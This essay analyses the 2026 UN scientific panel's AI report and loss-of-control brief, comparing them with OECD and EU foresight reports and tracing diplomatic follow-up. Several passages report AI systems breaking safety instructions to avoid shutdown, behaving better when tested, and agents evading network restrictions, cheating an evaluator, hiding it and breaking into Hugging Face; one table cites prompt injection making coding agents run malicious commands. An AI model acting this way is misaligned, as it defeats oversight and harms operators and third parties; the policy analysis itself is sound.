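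The panel first met in March 2026 and released its report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa told journalists at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript. They drew on nearly 400 publications, including academic papers, preprints and documents from AI companies, and did no experiments of their own.

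Parts of the report show signs of haste. In the economics chapter, the panel reports a survey of economists and other experts and gives the median estimate of AI's contribution to US productivity growth as about 1.2% a year by 2030. In a footnote, it describes the same 1.2% as total productivity growth, which would include growth from other sources. An official who copied the figure from the main text could greatly overstate the effect of AI.

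### What the panel found

The United Nations report has an executive summary, an explanation of why the assessment is needed now, eight general findings, chapters on seven subjects and a list of gaps in the evidence. It leaves out military AI, which the panel's mandate excludes. The table shows some of the evidence behind its main findings.

| Finding | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it | Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
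| A few companies and countries control development | The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025 |
| AI serves most languages poorly | Over 7,000 languages exist, and models are optimised for a small fraction of them |
| Agents change what governments have to oversee | Hidden instructions made widely used coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
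| AI can weaken a shared sense of reality | Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and their false claims persuaded people as well as true ones |
| Children need particular protection | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes |

The panel found the clearest benefits in systems built for a particular task and supported by working institutions. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The screening prevented blindness because an existing care network made sure patients got treatment afterwards.

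The design of an AI tool can matter as much as access to it. In an experiment in Türkiye with nearly a thousand secondary-school students, those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice than those without AI, and those whose AI tutor gave hints and led them through the steps did 127% better. On a later test of what they had learned, the ordinary chatbot's users underperformed, so a ministry that looked only at practice scores would have wrongly judged both systems a success.

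Evidence on employment is less clear. Among US workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other work, but studies in Denmark found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel takes this difference as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. The effect could also have appeared first in the United States, and evidence from two countries is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

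The panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions: economy-wide productivity, the labour market, the use of AI by non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons, the environment, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance measures, and the long-term effects on individuals and societies. Some of these gaps will take time to fill, and others require access to companies' AI systems. The companies decide how much outsiders learn about those systems, and the panel has no power to demand more.

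### The evidence dilemma

The panel's most general argument is that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel takes the idea from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also led, so the two documents are not independent sources for it.

Bengio told journalists that studies of AI and jobs usually take one or two years. The panel cites research showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the best systems at the end of an 18-month study can handle tasks 6 to 23 times as long as the best systems at the start could. Even correct findings about the earlier systems may then be a poor guide to the newer ones.

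In this dilemma, whether governments should act early depends on how much harm acting too early or too late would do, and whether anyone could undo it. Rules based on weak evidence can prevent useful applications or deal with the wrong danger. A requirement that companies report serious incidents is cheap, easy to repeal and a source of further evidence, so governments could reasonably introduce one now. A permanent ban on a type of research would need a stronger case. The panel includes incident reporting, monitoring after release and independent testing among its responses but, as its mandate requires, does not tell governments to adopt them.

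Secretary-General António Guterres was less restrained, telling governments at the launch, "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). This was his political conclusion from the report, not the scientists'.

### The warning of catastrophe

The panel warns in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and effective ways of managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It describes two ways this could happen. People with little expertise could use AI to commit fraud, attack computer systems or misuse biotechnology. People could also lose control of highly autonomous AI, because no reliable method exists for controlling it.

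The evidence for the second danger includes laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and might behave better during tests. The panel adds that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up AI progress, which would make systems harder to control if they eventually outsmarted people.

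These findings show that the danger is possible, but not how likely it is. A model that resists shutdown in a test may lack the ability or opportunity to do so elsewhere. In the press release for the launch, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Engineers cannot guarantee that an aircraft will never crash either, but they can estimate the risk from decades of accident records. Nobody has comparable records for highly autonomous AI, so the lack of a guarantee is more worrying for AI than for aircraft, though it does not show that the probability of disaster is high.

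The panel warns of catastrophe openly, where busy officials will read it, but the rest of the report does not develop the warning much. It covers loss of control in a few short passages and omits it from the list of evidence gaps, although the probability of losing control is one of the largest unknowns in the report. The panel's examples of future briefs include child safety, the environment, space and financial markets, but not loss of control.

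### One path to self-improving agents

The panel has a short passage on "possible future artificial intelligence trajectories". Despite the plural, it contains a single sequence.

| Stage | What the panel expects |
|---|---|
| Short term | Larger models, widespread use of reasoning models, and early agents that handle real tasks |
| Medium term | AI that reasons about cause and effect, networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, mature tools for understanding models, and established governance frameworks |
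| Long term | Agents that organise and improve themselves, exponential acceleration, AI as an economic actor, and convergence with quantum computing and biotechnology |

The panel gives no dates or probabilities for the stages, and no alternatives to them. It says that shortages of energy and good data hamper steady progress, but does not describe a future in which they stop it. At the start of the same chapter, it says that the field is moving towards agent networks and "ultimately, self-improving systems", which makes the last stage sound expected rather than just possible.

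This format has some advantages. The passage takes a minute to read, and 40 people could agree on it within weeks without negotiating a date for each stage. Officials can also see from it that the panel takes self-improving AI seriously. Readers of the OECD's four trajectories can choose the one that suits their existing plans, whereas the panel offers no reassuring scenario in which AI progress levels off.

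The main disadvantage of the sequence is that it leaves out the case the executive summary warns about, in which capabilities advance faster than people's ability to control them. In the sequence, tools for understanding models and rules for governing them mature in the medium term, before agents begin to improve themselves. If events happen in that order, people will have much of what they need to control the most dangerous systems by the time those systems arrive. A set of scenarios, rather than a single sequence, would have included both cases.

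The difference matters for a government that is considering a national institute to test AI, which might take four years to set up.

| Future | Value of the institute |
|---|---|
| Control tools and rules mature before self-improving agents | It opens in time and can use the new tools |
| Self-improving agents come first | It opens too late for the greatest danger, so agreements with institutes that already exist are more urgent |
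| Progress levels off before agents can improve themselves | It is still useful for finding bias, security flaws and errors in local languages, but there is less hurry |

The panel's sequence covers only the first row. An official who relied on it might approve the institute without considering what to do before it opens.

Within months, the order of the stages was already open to question, because part of the long-term stage seemed to be arriving before the mature tools and established rules of the medium term. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of a doubling in the pace of progress there. People still directed that research, so it was not yet self-improvement in the panel's sense.

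At the launch, Bengio described one future in which AI companies "hit a wall", another in which exponential progress continues, and a third in which AI accelerates its own development. He had heard people in companies say that the third might be 18 months to two years away, and considered himself agnostic. He said policymakers need decisions that hold up in every plausible case. If AI levelled off, he explained, other countries could soon catch up, but if it kept improving exponentially, the gap between rich and poor countries would probably grow.

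Those remarks amount to a small set of scenarios, and including them would have improved the report. But scenarios that differ only in AI capabilities might not be enough. Bengio said that economists usually disagree about AI's effects because they imagine different technical futures. According to the panel's footnote on the expert survey, however, most of the disagreement remained when the experts considered the same technical scenario, because they differed over how labour markets would absorb AI. If so, the panel's future scenarios should vary the responses of employers and governments as well as the technology. The panel promises to examine trajectories more deeply in later work, and its next annual report is due before a UN meeting in May 2027.

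### Reactions to the report

Tony Oweke had negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries. A few weeks before the report came out, he argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel faces two competing needs: governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. Bodies that fail to balance the two lose their authority. The panel's broad membership helps it take account of political realities. Mistakes like the one about productivity are a small threat to its scientists' independence, and more time for the next report should help.

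Fudan University's favourable review praises the panel for replacing a contest of opinions with shared evidence and for treating developing countries as participants in governance rather than just recipients of technology. It also notes the short timetable and the dependence on a few rich donors. Sympathetic readers of a broad consensus report can choose which parts to emphasise. This review covers loss of control as one problem among several and never mentions the warning of catastrophic outcomes, whereas the central warning on the web page for the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

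Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who design and train them. He sees this as the latest step in a shift that began with the OECD's 2019 definition, and fears that policies based on the report will repeat the omission. He is right about the definition, and lawmakers do copy definitions. His criticism is less convincing when applied to the whole report, because the panel also writes that many important decisions are made inside private firms and that AI's persuasiveness is "engineered, not inevitable".

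### The briefs on agents and on capacity

The panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports, and had issued at least two by late November 2026. The later one covers what countries need to benefit from AI. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN Innovation Network, presents the main finding as good news for poorer countries: they do not have to build the most advanced models. They can start with systems for particular tasks in health or farming, and native speakers can help test how well AI works in local languages.

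The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's earlier brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from 21 September, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel's examples in July had not included this subject, but its priorities changed after a summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio explained that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

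The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable. It separates what happened from what more capable agents might do, while the July report presents a single sequence without that distinction.

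In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject this emphasis. They question why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and argue that it treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. In their view, the panel gives too much attention to abstract fears about loss of control and too little to corporate liability, which has long made companies more careful. They also find the panel opaque.

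Bengio's three conditions suggest that both sides are partly right. If all three are necessary, removing any one would have prevented the break-in. A company can do most about the environment, by limiting what its agents can reach, and the threat of damages gives it a strong reason to do so. But liability does not explain why the agents pursued such a goal, and the environment becomes harder to secure as agents get better at finding loopholes. Better corporate security might have been enough for the systems of 2026, but the panel is concerned with later systems, for which it might not be.

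## How consensus and mandates shape what the reports say

The UN Scientific Panel covered loss of control in a few short passages in July 2026 and in a whole brief in September. The break-in at Hugging Face explains much of that change. But the content of an official report also depends on who has to agree to its wording and what governments have asked it to cover. These constraints help explain why most of the reports contain no probabilities, why they often list equal numbers of benefits and risks, and why the panel does not write about weapons.

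### Three routes to publication

Hobbs and colleagues, who wrote the OECD's scenarios for 2030, took comments from the Expert Group and from government delegates to the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD initiative that also admits non-OECD countries such as India. The authors thank the delegations of Brazil, Greece, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Slovenia, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is not on the list. Readers cannot tell which sentences changed after the comments. The notice at the front attributes the opinions to the authors, so no delegation has to defend the text. But OECD staff will need the same governments' goodwill for their next project, so they have some reason to avoid wording that would annoy those governments.

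Governments choose the UN panel's members and subject but do not edit its reports. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members to continue disclosing them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members draft and review the reports themselves. According to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its findings need no review or approval by the UN. Members then affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, which lets them sign without accepting every sentence.

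Governments regain some influence after publication. The co-chairs hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether the panel's terms of reference continue. Members who want the panel to survive therefore have to keep enough governments satisfied, although there is no evidence that this has changed a finding.

The European Commission often sets the question for a study and has outside contractors write the report. For its study of AI in 2040, it hired outside institutes. Its representatives joined the experts who developed the first five scenarios, and the institutes then wrote the report. Such studies normally carry a notice that the views are the contractor's, so the Commission can cite the conclusions it likes and disown the rest. It can also publish ideas that no commissioner would want to sign, including a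 future in which superintelligence makes some of its own decisions. The Commission influences the results mainly by setting the question. It asked about European research and innovation, and the resulting scenarios differ mainly in how well Europe does.

### What agreement does to a sentence

On a hypothetical panel of 40, every member accepts that people could lose control of AI within 20 years, 30 think the chance is above 1%, and 15 think it is above 10%. If a sentence needs the support of 36 members, the report can call loss of control "possible" but can't include either number. A reassuring sentence that puts the chance at 10% or less would also fail, with only 25 supporters. Consensus therefore removes both alarming and reassuring numbers, and does not in itself favour optimists. Its effect on readers may be less balanced, because an official without a number will probably plan for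 the future that looks most like the present.

The panel's September brief, for example, states that "some experts consider outcomes like human marginalisation or extinction plausible", that others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. Tucker and colleagues, who quote the passage, think it still gives too much space to a contested danger, because companies' misbehaviour is reason enough to act. A reader who fears extinction could just as fairly complain that the passage does not indicate how many experts hold each view.

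According to the OECD, some members of its Expert Group suggested in September 2023 that the group keep its consensus at a high level, because the specifics of AI's impact tend to be more divisive. Others proposed the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a controversy until they agree on a fair description of their disagreement. Panel members would then have to agree only on what each side believes, and the report could include the full range of their estimates. The OECD promised only to let members check that drafts described the debates fairly.

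The need for consensus cannot fully explain the missing probabilities, however. Hobbs and colleagues did not need 40 people to agree on their text, but they still assigned no probabilities because they thought the evidence was too uncertain.

The OECD's final report lists ten risks and ten benefits because of its format, not because of the experts' ratings. The first longlist had 43 risks and 21 benefits, so almost half of the benefits made the final list, compared with fewer than a quarter of the risks. If staff had instead picked the 20 most important items from both lists together, and the experts had rated risks and benefits equally, about 13 of the 20 would have been risks. The number might have been higher still, since the experts rated risks somewhat higher. The counts are a rough guide, because staff could have split one large risk into several small ones.

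Official authors are also careful about blame. In its July report, the United Nations panel names Nvidia, TSMC and ASML when it discusses market share, and Anthropic when it describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in a highly secure operating system. But when it describes a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to join it in an alternate reality, it does not name the company that made the chatbot and calls the problem "industry-wide". This caution is reasonable, since families have sued chatbot companies over such deaths.

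The September brief departs from this practice by naming OpenAI in its title. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that should have stayed separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The panel could safely name the company because its account relied partly on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

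A report can name a company without holding it responsible. Tucker and colleagues point to the phrase "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which puts software in the place of the people who built and deployed it. They also quote a note in the brief that traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices", so the panel did not ignore the company's part, but they complain that the rest of the wording makes that part easy to forget.

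### Why the panel cannot study military AI

The clearest effect of a mandate is that the panel does not address military AI. Governments tightened this restriction within weeks, as successive drafts of the resolution released by the UN (2025) show. In the second revision, from June 2025, the words "non-military domain" only describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. In the third, which the UN (2025) also released in June, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth, which the UN (2025) dates to 17 July, extends the limit to "the activities of the Panel", and the final text keeps that wording.

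The drafts give no reason for the change. Governments with large armed forces may have wanted to keep scientists away from their weapons programmes, and others may have accepted this to get a panel at all. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which would have been harder if a major military power had objected.

The panel interprets the limit broadly. It leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse, but covers such misuse by non-state groups. The line is hard to draw, because a model that finds flaws in an operating system is equally useful to a criminal gang and an army's hacking unit. The panel can assess the danger from the gang but not from the army, which probably has more money, better staff and more important targets.

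The exclusion also limits what the panel can study about loss of control. Armed forces may have an unusually strong reason to remove people from decisions, since a commander who waits for human approval could lose to one who does not, but the panel cannot examine whether this pressure makes AI harder to control. Another resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military AI but excludes civilian AI. Neither text is well suited to a system that a company develops for civilians and an army then adapts.

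Experts may still consider military AI important. The High-level Advisory Body, which worked under different terms, warned in its 2024 report for the United Nations that autonomous weapons raise serious legal, security and humanitarian questions. Respondents to its risk survey ranked armed conflict second among 14 areas of harm.

### Do benefits and governance gaps crowd out catastrophe?

The usual description of these reports is that they favour benefits and governance gaps over catastrophe. The table compares seven of them.

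| Report | AGI, superintelligence and loss of control | Benefits and risks | Probabilities | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations advisory body, 2024 | Loss of control is part of one survey item out of 14; brief mention of fears of extinction | A survey of each | None | Yes, briefly |
| OECD priorities, 2024 | Misaligned objectives are one of ten risks, but not in the abstract | Ten of each | None in the lists | Not among the ten risks |
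| Fraunhofer ISI scenarios for the Commission, 2025 | AGI and superintelligence in one scenario out of five | Europe catches up or leads in three of five | None | One scenario about rearmament |
| Joint Research Centre outlook, 2025 | One sentence on "generalised intelligence" | Benefits and policy questions for each of four trends | Rarely any | Not among the four trends |
| Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 | One box on AGI and one on superintelligence; neither discusses loss of control | Neither; capabilities only | None, deliberately | No section |
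| United Nations panel, July 2026 | Several short passages on loss of control; AGI and superintelligence in a sentence about terminology | One of eight general findings is mainly about benefits | None for catastrophe | Excluded |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI brief, September 2026 | Loss of control is the whole subject | Risks only | None | Excluded |

The description fits the reports of 2024 and 2025 fairly well, since the OECD's lists are equal and Europe succeeds in three of the five scenarios. The Advisory Body's plan for a scientific panel also gave more attention to benefits. It called for quarterly research digests on how AI could help with the UN's development goals, but only occasional reports on new risks or gaps in governance.

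By 2026 the claim about benefits no longer held for the UN panel. Seven of the eight general findings in its July report are mainly about risks, unequal access or weak governance. The warning was easy for at least some readers to see, because The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story from the day of the launch under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Hobbs and colleagues treat superintelligence by 2030 as plausible, which would have been striking in an OECD paper a few years earlier.

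The claim about governance gaps is better supported. Even where the July report discusses agents that people might not be able to control, its heading calls them "a governance step change", and the danger doesn't influence the rest of the analysis. Of the seven documents, only the September brief bases its whole analysis on the possibility of losing control.

### Mandate, membership, consensus or evidence?

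Mandates fully explain the panel's silence on weapons and largely explain the Commission's interest in European success. They explain much less about the OECD. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) includes the possible arrival of AGI in the group's remit, so the group was free to discuss it at greater length. The General Assembly dropped the Advisory Body's bias towards benefits and let the panel issue briefs on any civilian subject "as it deems necessary". The panel used this freedom to start with loss of control.

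The reports contain less about catastrophe than the membership of the groups behind them would suggest. Stuart Russell, who co-chaired the OECD group, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, are both well known for their concern about losing control of AI. The panel's other members seem to have influenced its choice of subjects. Its report takes its figures on neglected languages from a study co-written by one member, Anna Korhonen, and its explanation of why fluent text is so often false from an article co-written by another, Bernhard Schölkopf. Experts with six weeks to write a report would be expected to draw on their own work. That helps to explain the report's wide range of subjects, but it doesn't explain the brief treatment of catastrophe.

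There is some evidence that the need for agreement affects what the reports say. Experts at the OECD's October 2022 workshop agreed on a statement about existential risks that is plainer than anything in the 2024 priorities. According to the OECD (2023), they came from industry, academia and the Secretariat, with no national delegations. But the workshop was part of a project on existential risks, so the choice of subject could also explain why the statement is plainer.

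The best evidence is the change in how the panel treated loss of control between July and September. Its mandate, 40 members and freedom from UN approval stayed the same. The biggest change was in the evidence, from laboratory tests in July to the Hugging Face incident by September. The comparison is imperfect, because a brief on one subject has more room for it than a general report, and the incident had made the subject prominent. Still, it suggests that the panel's standards of evidence did more than its mandate or membership to keep loss of control in the background.

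Such standards make the evidence dilemma especially severe for an irreversible disaster, because the most convincing evidence would arrive with the disaster itself. The Hugging Face incident was useful to the panel because it was serious enough to count as evidence without being catastrophic.

### The record of climate assessments

Climate science has a longer record of how consensus affects warnings. The Advisory Body named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model for an AI panel. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, and government delegations approve the summaries line by line.

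Critics describe two ways this process can understate danger, the first of which is political. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of an expert workshop, notes that the need for consensus exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates. It adds that IPCC reports have historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. Workshop participants expected a similar body for AI to face the same pressure, since AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present risks conservatively.

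A second effect of seeking consensus is that authors often give priority to expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because they can agree on those. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) is broadly favourable to the IPCC but acknowledges this critique, which Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues made in 2007. In the standard example, the IPCC projected in 2007 that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded rapid future changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists did not understand well enough to estimate. The omission was clear in the text, but a planner who copied only the range into a flood-defence budget would have left out one of the most dangerous possibilities.

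The political problem should be smaller for the UN's AI panel, because no government approves its text, but the problem with numbers probably still applies. The July report has precise results for mathematics students in Türkiye and eye patients in India, but no figure for loss of control. A hurried official would find the figures on schools and clinics much easier to use.

The comparison has limits. Climate scientists could later check their projections against measured temperatures and sea levels. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the risk of losing control of AI, so nobody can tell whether the AI panel understates the danger, overstates it or has it about right. The IPCC also has not always erred in the same direction. Its first assessment, in 1990, projected somewhat faster warming than occurred.

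### Stories that nobody had to approve

Independent authors can choose a single future and describe it in detail. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. It follows a fictional AI company almost month by month as its systems take over its research, and then splits into two endings. In one, a superintelligence that its makers cannot control kills nearly everyone. Critics objected particularly to the dates, which relied on the assumption that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete would come faster than the last. Hobbs and colleagues use a similar curve for only one of their four scenarios, so an official who rejects that curve can still plan with the other three.

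*Europe 2031* (2026), which took *AI 2027* as a major inspiration, is about Europe losing its independence. It follows a Commission official and a European who founds a start-up in Silicon Valley, from January 2025 to March 2031. Near the end, the American vice president tells the leaders of the Netherlands, France and Germany to hand over control of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, or lose access to American computing power, and the EU gives in.

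It is hard to imagine an intergovernmental body publishing that plot. The United States and the Netherlands both belong to the OECD, and the Commission would have to approve a story in which its own officials fail to understand what is happening. Daan Juijn, one of the people behind the project, said, "For many people, we said the quiet part out loud" (Schaefer, 2026, *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*).

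A dated story is also easier to check than an undated set of scenarios. In *Europe 2031*, the EU loses access to leading American models in 2029. According to Schaefer, two days after the story was published, the US government told Anthropic to keep its latest model from non-US citizens and anyone outside the country. Readers could see at once that the story's date was three years too late, although its authors say the exact dates are not the point.

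The critics Schaefer interviewed disliked both the story and its advice. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said the story ignored European successes such as the code of practice for large AI models. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute thought it unfair to portray Commission officials as out of touch. The authors want Europe to relax its rules on building data centres and to work with American companies. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe said that spending public money on such partnerships would create a false sense of security. Juijn replied that few European firms can build data centres on that scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American data centres in Europe.

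This dispute shows a weakness of using a single story. American-owned data centres look useful if the main danger is a shortage of computing power, and much less useful if it is American pressure. *Europe 2031* includes both dangers in one sequence of events, so readers cannot see how the advice would perform if only one occurred. A set of scenarios could consider each danger separately.

Critics also complained that *Europe 2031* neglects AI safety. Its authors believe there is a serious chance that AI goes badly wrong, in the worst cases causing human extinction, but they say so in their answers to readers' questions, not in the story. They left the subject out on purpose, arguing that Europe needs power before it can reduce the risks. Independent authors therefore do not necessarily give catastrophe more space than official ones do. Some contributors to *Europe 2031* had also been on the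 core writing team of the International AI Safety Report, an official assessment with a different purpose, in which those risks are central.

### What consensus is good for

Governments are unlikely to negotiate about a danger that only one side believes in. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis's view that a shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. They also recommend covering benefits as well as risks, to engage as many countries as possible. On this view, reports discuss benefits partly to attract a wider audience. A health minister in a poor country has little reason to read 50 pages about superintelligence, but might read about a cheap test for eye disease and then continue to the warning about agents.

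The UN panel has a better claim than any think tank to speak across political divisions. Its members include nationals of the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel, India and Pakistan. They do not represent their governments, which can ignore the report, but it would be difficult to dismiss their warning of catastrophe as an American plan to hold back competitors or a Chinese plan to slow the leaders. Because a broad group had to accept the wording, some members probably believe something stronger than the warning states.

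Breadth also has practical value. The panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A mistake like that could kill a patient today, but it would not come up in a story about American and European companies racing to build more powerful AI.

Pouget and Dennis recommend several complementary reports rather than one, each with different contributors, because countries have different priorities and expertise. The UN panel could then report only what nearly all its members accept, while a smaller group published each member's estimate of the chance of losing control of AI, including estimates that a consensus report would exclude.

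## Effects on international and European agendas

Official foresight is meant to improve decisions, so it matters whether these reports have changed any. A citation is the weakest evidence of influence, because it shows only that someone knew about the report. The evidence is stronger if a government adopted one of the report's proposals, and strongest if the government would not have acted without that proposal.

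A government can cite a report and adopt its proposal even if the report did not decide the matter. For example, an expert group might recommend a national institute for testing AI, and a minister might quote the group when opening one a year later. If the finance ministry had set aside the money before the experts first met, their report would not have been decisive, although it might have helped the minister defend the spending. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a report, so the best available evidence of its influence is the order of events and the other reasons governments had for acting.

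### What became of the seven recommendations

The UN's High-level Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024. Three days later, at the Summit of the Future, heads of state and government adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation, by consensus. In slides about its work, the advisory body quotes the passages of the Compact that draw on its ideas. The table compares these passages with the body's recommendations.

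| Recommendation | What governments agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A commitment in the Compact, then a resolution in August 2025 that created the panel | Adopted, for civilian AI only |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | A yearly dialogue of up to two days, alongside existing UN meetings | Adopted on a smaller scale |
| AI standards exchange | An appeal to standards organisations to work together on compatible standards | Reduced to an appeal |
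| Capacity development network | A request for ways to pay for capacity-building | Aim accepted, but no network |
| Global fund for AI | A request that the Secretary-General develop voluntary financing options, taking the proposed fund into account | Reduced to a study of options |
| Global AI data framework | Encouragement for countries to cooperate on representative, high-quality data sets | Reduced to encouragement |
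| AI office in the Secretariat | A request for a proposal for a digital office, built on the technology envoy's existing one | Broadened beyond AI |

The right-hand column describes the position after the Compact, except for the panel and the dialogue, whose terms governments settled in 2025.

Governments rejected none of the seven proposals outright. They agreed most readily to the two that create forums for assessing evidence or for discussion, and weakened those that needed new money or the cooperation of organisations outside the UN's control. The General Assembly has no authority over the standards bodies, for example, so diplomats may have been able to do no more than appeal to them. During the same summit, Google's chief executive announced a $120 million fund for AI education and training. The money serves some of the same purposes as the proposed global fund, but the company decides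 how to spend it.

The dialogue also lost some of its proposed content. The Advisory Body had suggested that governments use it to voluntarily share significant AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of state agencies to respond. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* lists the main topics that governments chose instead, including capacity gaps, human rights, transparency and open-source AI. Incident-sharing, one of the few suggestions that would have required governments to act between meetings, is not on the list.

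### From consensus to recorded votes

Support for the panel and the dialogue was unanimous on paper until governments had to appoint people.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Consensus | | |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the panel and the dialogue | Consensus | | |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
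| 25 November 2026 | Committee draft on the UN's role in AI governance | 79 | 57 | 47 |

The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* mentions a recorded vote at the August 2025 meeting in which only the United States voted against. The vote concerned cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and could easily be misreported as a vote on AI.

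Six months later the United States did object to the panel. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the US representative asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of regulating technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who it said had helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

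Few US allies joined the United States in opposing the panel. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming it. The vote of 117 to 2 understates the importance of US opposition, because the United States dominates AI computing power. To get information from AI companies, the panel needs American cooperation more than it needs additional votes.

The November vote was on a draft that Russia had introduced in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI for development, and also covers support for the panel and the dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the opponents included the EU, which had welcomed the panel in February. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier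 commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. It would therefore be wrong to count the 57 as opponents of the panel, though the vote does show that governments no longer agree on how to support it.

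### What the Geneva meeting produced

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a few days after the panel released its report. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, charities, universities and other organisations took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

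The main result was a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence". AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access. Gaps in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment. Developers and governments must consider human rights, particularly the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

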